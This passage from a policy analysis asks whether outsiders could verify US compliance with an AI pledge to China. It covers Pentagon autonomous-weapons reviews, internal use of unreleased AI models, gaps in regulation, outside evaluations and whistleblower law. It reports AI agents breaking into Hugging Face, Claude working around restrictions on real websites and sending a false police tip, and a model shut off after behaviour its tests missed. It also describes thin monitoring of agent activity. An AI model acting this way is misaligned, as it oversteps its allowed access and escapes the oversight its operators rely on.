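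Some weapons are exempt from this review, including certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive does not cover cyber weapons at all. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review for an urgent military need, although lawyers must still examine the weapon.

An outsider would have great difficulty telling a waived weapon from a reviewed one, because the two could look identical on a runway or in a video of a strike. The difference is recorded in a file that few people read. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it for any that did. Even with the official answer,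 a specialist reporter could not tell which was true.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 has since required the secretary of defense to report to Congress each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including waivers. The armed services and appropriations committees should therefore be able to tell which weapons were fully reviewed and which received waivers. A foreign government would have to rely on someone releasing or leaking the report. Even a complete list would reveal little about compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, because an officer could use a fully reviewed weapon carelessly or supervise a waived one closely.

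The review may also miss the most important software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although the software behind them increasingly combines sensor data and assigns targets. A human might trigger each drone strike after a program had made every important choice. CSIS wants the directive to cover these programs as weapons in their own right.

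### A larger budget and an overdue revision

At the May hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, the subcommittee's chair, told Michael that the Pentagon was pairing AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not written for. She asked whether the department had formally reviewed its rules. Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing lessons from the war with Iran and the abilities of adversaries, but he did not say that the department had done such a review. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor, part of the planned Golden Dome missile shield, meant to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. An officer would have little time to decide whether to fire, so most of the human judgment would have to go into the rules that the machine followed.

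According to Ernst, the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, as its director calls it in the *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), could rise from $225 million to $55 billion in fiscal year 2027. CSIS puts the request at roughly $54 billion. Either figure is about 240 times the earlier budget, but Congress can cut the request. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October Hegseth sought $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

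Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. By early December the Pentagon appeared not to have published a new version. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would write the review into law and prohibit AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and require autonomous weapons to record how they selected targets, which an inspector investigating a strike would need to know. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's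 operational testing office to check the weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less detailed and would mainly require the Pentagon to update the directive.

The Pentagon may start setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command before Congress agrees to it. Hegseth announced the command in September, and its planners are due to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December. The planners wrote in a memo that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a full combatant command still requires a law, but Hegseth could start much of the work with powers he already has.

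### Can secret oversight reassure a rival?

Congressional oversight exists to protect American laws, money and citizens, and it could do that well without giving China any information. Even if a committee thoroughly investigated a waived program and found that officers supervised every strike, its members could not show Beijing the evidence.

Defenders of the American system can reply that oversight prevents breaches even when nothing becomes public. An official considering a breach must consider that a lawyer has to approve the plan, an inspector may ask for the logs, an opposition senator can block a budget and a later administration will inherit the files. If this deters enough officials, China gets American compliance without seeing what produced it.

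The reply is strongest where a pledge matches a rule Americans want for themselves. In 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI must not weaken human control over nuclear weapons, and Slotkin said at the May hearing that a human should always decide whether to launch one. An official who secretly gave that decision to a machine would risk infuriating both parties.

Deterrence is weaker when a breach harms only China. No notification law requires officials to report a program merely because it breaks an understanding between leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Trump's June memorandum does not make outside regulators responsible for military AI. At the hearing, Ernst told Michael that senators did not want their oversight taken as opposition to the Pentagon's goals, and Slotkin spoke of bipartisan support for winning the AI race. A committee leader who learned that a lawful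 program had gained an advantage by ignoring the Shenzhen understanding might well decide to protect the program.

The 2019 statement about the senior review shows how hard it is to measure deterrence from outside. Officials may have avoided building weapons that needed approval because the review was demanding, which would count as a success for oversight. They may also have used exemptions and waivers. Beijing would have the same difficulty interpreting silence from the few members of Congress briefed on a waived program. Those members would be silent whether the United States was keeping its promise, nobody had told them about a breach, or they had approved of one.

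## What can outsiders see of models that AI companies use but have not released?

Congress votes on the money for secret Pentagon programs, but a private company can use its newest model on its own servers without such a vote, and its managers largely decide what the public hears about it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), written for Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception, found that governance of such internal deployment appeared to be absent. Three American states have since passed laws that deal with internal deployment, and the EU has begun to enforce one, but none of these laws was designed to inform a rival government.

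### Why the strongest models work inside the company first

Developers need time before releasing a model to test it and add safeguards. Stix and colleagues point to a stronger motive for keeping a model in-house. An AI company's researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that can do part of their job helps to build its successor. The company with the best model therefore extends its lead, and it may prefer not to sell competitors access to it. They expected companies to release less as a result, and to use some of the most advanced systems only internally.

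Apollo's forecast about research work has held up well. When Apollo made it, Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a later Apollo paper (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. The forecast about models that are never released is harder to check, because outsiders can't count models that companies keep secret. Developers also have a reason to release models, since they need revenue, and the leading ones still sell access to very strong models.

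*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the models companies use internally differ from those they release. A public chatbot is trained and filtered to refuse dangerous requests. Company researchers often use a "helpful-only" version, which tries to do whatever they ask, because the company knows who is using it and refusals interfere with their work. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as permission to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

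Outsiders can also learn about a public model in ways they cannot learn about an internal one. Customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors measure their own products against it. Engineers in Beijing can test it by sending it questions, even if they have to disguise where they are, but they cannot do that with a model that only employees can use.

### Three gaps in the law

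Kwon and Casper, who work at MIT, found three gaps in American and European AI rules as of January 2026 through which internal use could escape oversight. They call one of them scope ambiguity. Many duties begin when a company "deploys" a model or places it on the market, and a model that only employees use may never reach that point. A company can also describe its internal use as research. Even a company acting in good faith would find it hard to separate the two, because a model that writes code for its successor is being used and tested at the same time.

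Another gap is that regulators usually assess a product at a fixed point, while a company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that passes an assessment in January and changes a little each day through February. By March it may have very different abilities, although the company judged each change too small to report. Continual changes would also weaken a pledge to leave a finished model idle for 60 days, because a company could claim that the model its staff were using was not yet finished.

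Finally, regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make it work), but officials would have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a highly capable internal model for years in violation of the bill, and that nobody would detect it unless an insider talked or the company released the model. A Chinese ministry would lack the department's legal powers, so it would be no better able to detect such a model.

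### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers models that companies use internally. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight. About every three months, each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so foreign governments cannot obtain them through a records request.

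Even the officials who receive the summaries may learn little from them. Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not require companies to submit the underlying test data and provides no independent way to check what they write. Companies must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but the law does not define that word. A company could also describe its risks honestly without mentioning when employees began using a model, the date that matters for a waiting period.

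Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the design in *Trust but Verify*. They describe a law that trusts companies to choose and disclose their safety practices but gives public bodies the power to verify those disclosures. But they want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but state officials said this one fell below the mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Most of the law's incident categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that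 the incident happened well before outside testers usually see a model. GovAI found that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, and did not list mandatory reports as a source.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use, including the confidential quarterly summaries, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It also requires large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and to renew every two years. Registration has opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but the law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The register will list developers but not their internal models. Kwon and Casper add that the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so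 it might not cover a company that did all of its work in other states.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor could check a company's account of itself against its records, which nobody does under the quarterly summaries. How much Beijing learned would depend on how much of the audit results became public. An auditor checking compliance with Illinois law would also have no duty to check whether a promise made in Shenzhen was being kept.

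### The EU's AI Act

On paper, the EU's AI Act gives regulators the most power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Hungary has proposed placing European safety teams inside the companies.

The act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of a commercial model does not count as scientific research, and that the act covers a system that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use. But according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers think the research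 exemption protects the testing in which AI agents got loose. The Commission may soon have to take a position, since Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that kept a model in California could also argue that it had put nothing into service in Europe.

Even where the act applies, a developer must give the Commission a detailed report on a model's abilities only once it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper found, officials would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. They can request more only if they have some reason to. OpenAI did officially report its runaway agents to European authorities after the Hugging Face break-in, but those authorities are friendly to the United States and their officials have a duty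 to protect confidential information.

| Law | What it yields about internal use | Who receives it | Could Beijing read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries; serious incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Only the published frameworks and, from 2027, an anonymized yearly report on incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only the published frameworks |
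| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent audits, from 2028 | The auditor sees the company's evidence | Only what the company or the state publishes |
| EU AI Act | General safety framework; serious incidents; further documents on request | The Commission's AI Office | Only what the company or the Commission publishes |

All four laws focus on danger, and a company can break a pledge without creating any danger it would have to report. Suppose the two governments had capped the amount of computing a developer may use to train a model. A company that secretly exceeded the cap could still truthfully tell California that it had assessed the new model and found a low risk of catastrophe. California officials who dislike President Trump would have a political motive to expose the breach, but the summary they received might not reveal it.

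### METR's look inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave the public its best look so far at internal models across several companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share the most capable internal models they had between February 16 and March 16. Its staff could read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

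The terms of access limited what METR could tell the public. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which of its non-public facts could appear in the public version. Companies could remove or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether any company started besides the four that finished. SpaceX, whose xAI models the Pentagon has cleared for its classified networks, was not among the four.

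METR disclosed that it had held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its choices. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. No second report on all four companies appears to have come out by early December, but METR did publish one on Anthropic, which Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date. Most of the decisive evidence in that report was blacked out. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through the project. A government would need almost exactly this kind of measurement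 to enforce a limit on computing.

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On November 16, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called it much more restrictive than he had promised.

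Apollo was to send six people into OpenAI for four months to study subjects that included internal deployment. By early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). The public heard about the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its access, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), whereas the companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn without any public notice. Apollo is not neutral, because it sells monitoring software and would benefit from wider access for evaluators. But an inspector who can publicly report being refused access gives a rival useful information,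 even if the inspector sees nothing else.

### What existed and what the public knew

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. Outsiders knew that the model existed, but few could measure its abilities. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them.

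In June the US government itself restricted who could use new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9 and unveiled Mythos 5 alongside it. Within days, Anthropic took both offline to comply with an order from Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On June 26 the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of American-approved defenders. The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol for customers the administration had approved. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, according to Forkast.

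In early June Trump signed an executive order to let the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if their developers agree. Vetting may catch dangerous flaws, but it also lengthens the time during which American officials and companies have access to a model that other governments cannot test. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rules for these reviews were still unpublished in September, although the largest developers had read them.

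OpenAI also revealed unreleased models by publishing their mathematical results. In September it published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, notes that the model behind it was unreleased. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. More than 20 efforts of that length could run one after another between two of California's quarterly summaries. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Outsiders could learn a great deal about the models' mathematical skill from these papers, but not when employees first had access to the models or what else they used them for.

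An episode in July is even more relevant to a waiting period. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company cut off access to an internal model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. The model's earlier work had led to the disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By the time OpenAI published this account on July 20, it had improved its safeguards and restored limited access, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). The public learned of both the shutdown and the restoration from OpenAI. Outsiders would find it just as hard to check whether a company had kept a promise to leave a model switched off.

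Internal use sometimes leaves traces outside the company. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

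One of the cases happened in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". During those two months, the police had direct evidence of what Anthropic's AI had done but did not recognize it. A foreign intelligence service that collected such traces would face the same problem, because a message from an internal model looks much like any other.

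| What existed or happened | When | When outsiders could see it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of internal models at four companies | Ended March 16 | Report in May | About 2 months |
| Mythos Preview, for selected organizations | April | A model of the same class on general sale, June 9 | About 2 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved customers | June 26 | General release of GPT-5.6, July 9 | 13 days |
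| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic's disclosure, October 9 | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Faster progress in OpenAI's pretraining | From early 2026 | OpenAI's data, November 22 | About 10 months |

The delays in the table range from two weeks to most of a year. They probably understate the usual wait, because they start from dates that someone chose to publish, often well after employees had begun using the model, and because the table leaves out anything still secret. Most of the delays are long enough to contain a full 60-day waiting period.

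### What companies choose to tell

The last row of the table comes from an unusually generous disclosure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they have not seen. The record includes years of results that competitors would have paid to see. METR used it to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. No law required OpenAI to publish the record, and a secretive state would probably not have allowed it. Even so, outsiders did not learn of the change until November, though it had begun around the start of the year.

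American companies voluntarily tell the public a good deal. They want to attract customers, investors and researchers, and some want to persuade governments that the technology is moving dangerously fast. These motives mainly encourage companies to publicize achievements. If the United States had promised not to use models above a certain level of ability, an announcement like the Navier–Stokes result could have revealed a violation, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. Companies made their past disclosures when they had little to hide from a treaty partner, so those disclosures are a poor guide to what they would publish under a strict pledge.

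Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose their internal use of AI sporadically and measure it in different ways. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, while OpenAI reports that its research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI labor for each human workday. Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more. Pistillo and colleagues ask a federal center for AI standards to write a common set of measures. They would let companies send the information to the government in confidence, which would help Washington much more than Beijing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a related proposal in October.

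Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned about what they call handoff, the gradual transfer of AI research, its supervision and eventually its decisions from people to AI agents. They worry that people will lose control of the technology. Handoff also affects whether a broken pledge would come to light. The usual case for American openness assumes that a breach would need many people, any of whom might talk, but employees cannot leak records that none of them has read. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most about one record in a million.

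However, the records still exist, and an investigator with a court order could search them, unlike the memories of a human team. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people also still make the most consequential decisions, including whether to approve a costly training run or deploy a model. If a company broke a limit on training or deployment, at least a few senior employees would know.

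## Do nondisclosure agreements and secrecy laws keep insiders quiet?

Whether those senior employees would tell anyone depends partly on what they have signed. Most have a contract with the company and can lose their jobs and shares if they break it. Those who work on secret government projects have also signed an agreement with the United States, and violating it can lead to prison. Since 2024, AI staff have won more freedom to criticize their employers, but not to reveal government secrets.

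### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the papers OpenAI gave departing employees combined a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids revealing specified information, with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even of things the public already knows. The clause had no end date, and signers could not mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

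The threat was powerful because AI companies pay their staff largely in equity. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Equity vests over several years and employees can sell it only at certain times, so an engineer may have several years' salary tied up in the company. An employer that can cancel the equity or block its sale can pressure employees to stay quiet without having to win a lawsuit.

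Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that company documents with his signature gave OpenAI that power. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause. It did not release them from their duty of confidentiality, so they could now call OpenAI reckless but still could not describe an unreleased model.

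In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally stopped workers from speaking out about risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post reported an allegation that staff needed the company's consent before they could give information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

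The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements since then. In any case, its rule protects people who report violations of securities law. To be covered, an employee who knew that the company had helped the government break a promise to China would have to argue that the breach also misled investors.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

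Employees can still fear dismissal after a company removes a restrictive clause from their agreements. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but other employees may still conclude that objecting is risky.

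### What changes with a security clearance

A company can release its staff from promises they made to it, as OpenAI did, but not from promises they made to the government. People who receive a security clearance sign a standard nondisclosure agreement, SF 312. It applies for life unless the government releases them in writing, and it lists dismissal, loss of the clearance and prosecution as possible consequences of a breach. The government can also claim any money they earn from a disclosure.

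The main criminal law is the Espionage Act of 1917. It punishes anyone who willfully passes national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it, with up to 10 years in prison for each offense. For information that is not in a document, prosecutors must also show that the leaker had reason to believe it could injure the United States or be used "to the advantage of any foreign nation". Proof that the United States had broken a promise to China would almost certainly give China an advantage. The act has no exception for whistleblowers, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. A leaker who went straight to Chinese officials could be charged under a harsher section of the act, which allows life imprisonment and in some cases death.

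People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also let the government review what they write before they publish it. This obligation usually lasts for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted for review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets.

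Suppose an engineer without a clearance works at one of the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers and hears that the company has switched off some of a model's refusals for a military customer. She can ask colleagues about it, consult any lawyer and complain to her managers. If she tells a reporter, she will probably lose her job and may be sued. Prosecutors could in principle also use the Espionage Act against her, since it isn't limited to people with clearances.

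Now suppose she gets a clearance to maintain the model on a classified network, where she sees records suggesting that officers approve strikes without reading them. She may discuss the records only with cleared people who need to know about them, so she cannot ask a friend on another team whether her worry is reasonable. Even her lawyer needs permission to hear the details. She cannot do the job without her clearance, and courts have rarely questioned the government's decisions to withdraw clearances since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). She would take a much greater risk by disclosing these records than by disclosing the much weaker evidence she had before.

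Criminal law also gives companies' secrets some protection. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 sets a prison term of up to 15 years for stealing a trade secret knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An engineer without a clearance who gave Beijing the training records of an unreleased model could face prison, even if those records proved that the company had exceeded an agreed limit.

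### The legal ways to report a secret

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence staff and contractors a legal way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress. They first report it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If the complaint went to the inspector general of the whole intelligence community, the director of national intelligence then has seven days to send it to the two intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the whistleblower can still approach the committees, but must first tell the inspector general and follow instructions on handling the secrets involved.

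An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress about such an activity. The law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", so an administration could say that disregarding the Shenzhen understanding was a policy choice the president was entitled to make. A whistleblower would have a stronger case if an official had also lied to the committees about it.

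In 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to complain about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers concluded that a president's conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity. Similar reasoning could block a complaint that a president had broken an understanding with Xi. Even so, the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and it became public about six weeks after the officer filed it. The president's opponents controlled the House and had a strong motive to pursue it.

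Employees of defense contractors have separate protection if they report illegality or abuse of authority connected with a Pentagon contract, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. This protection covers reports to a member of Congress, an inspector general or the GAO, among others, but not to the press. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act gives civilian employees of the Pentagon's non-intelligence offices broader protection, which can cover what they tell reporters, unless the information is classified.

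### New protections for AI staff

California's SB 53 was the first state law to include whistleblower rules written for frontier AI companies. It bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem, and from punishing them for doing so. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

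SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who came across evidence might not qualify. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments restricted eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The employee must also be reporting either a violation of SB 53 itself or a danger that stems from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a risk would not count if it came from federal activity that broke a political promise to China but not American law.

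The most important federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, led the group that introduced it on May 15, 2025. The sponsors say restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Twenty-two groups later wrote to the responsible committee in support, pointing out that insiders had often reported conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

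The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to reach California's threshold of 50 casualties. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the secretary of labor, and could sue in federal court if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back and twice the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

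An engineer who discovered an American breach might be able to use the danger clause. She could argue that machines were making decisions about force that humans had promised to make, and that this could start a war by accident. That argument would be harder to make about a company that had trained a model slightly larger than an agreed limit. The bill also protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information, so she would still have to follow the existing rules on secrets. It would restrain her employer but would not prevent the government from withdrawing her clearance.

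Congress has not passed the bill. As of August 3, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced. Grassley and Coons have tried a faster route by proposing nearly the same protections as an amendment to the 2027 defense authorization bill. They submitted the amendment on June 24, and it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators could call it up later (Congressional Record, 2026). By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate does not appear to have voted on the amendment by early December. A draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte,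 2026), also includes whistleblower protections.

Gitau and colleagues, who work for two groups that study AI whistleblowing and AI risk, support S.1792 but have found several gaps in it:

- It voids a nondisclosure agreement only once someone has made a protected report. Staff who wrongly believe that the agreement binds them may never report anything.
- It leaves out independent evaluators such as METR's staff, who work for their own organization and not for the AI company they are examining.
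- It does not say whether double back pay includes unvested equity.
- It does not stop an employer from withdrawing its sponsorship of a foreign worker's visa.
- It does not protect people who go public, even when official channels have failed.

Gitau and colleagues would protect insiders who go public when the danger is imminent or official channels have failed or would be futile, but not when they disclose classified information. Their improved bill would therefore still not protect a cleared engineer who told a newspaper about a secret breach. That is a reasonable concession in a proposal that needs votes from both parties, but it means that even reformers would not protect the public disclosures that could reveal such a breach to Beijing.

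| Law | Who can use it | Who may receive the report | Would it cover a report that the United States broke a pledge to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Only if the breach also violated SB 53 or created a catastrophic risk; the law excludes risks from lawful federal activity |
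| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI companies' current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Only if the breach also violated federal law or involved a serious danger to which someone had failed to respond |
| Defense contractor law | Contractors' employees, except on intelligence work | Congress, inspectors general, the GAO and certain other officials | Only if it involved illegality, abuse of authority or a danger to public health or safety |
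| Intelligence whistleblower law | Intelligence staff and contractors | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Possibly, if officials accept it as an urgent concern and not a policy dispute |

### What AI staff have been willing to say

Despite these risks, AI staff have become much more outspoken. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees publicly called for government restraint of their own industry by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

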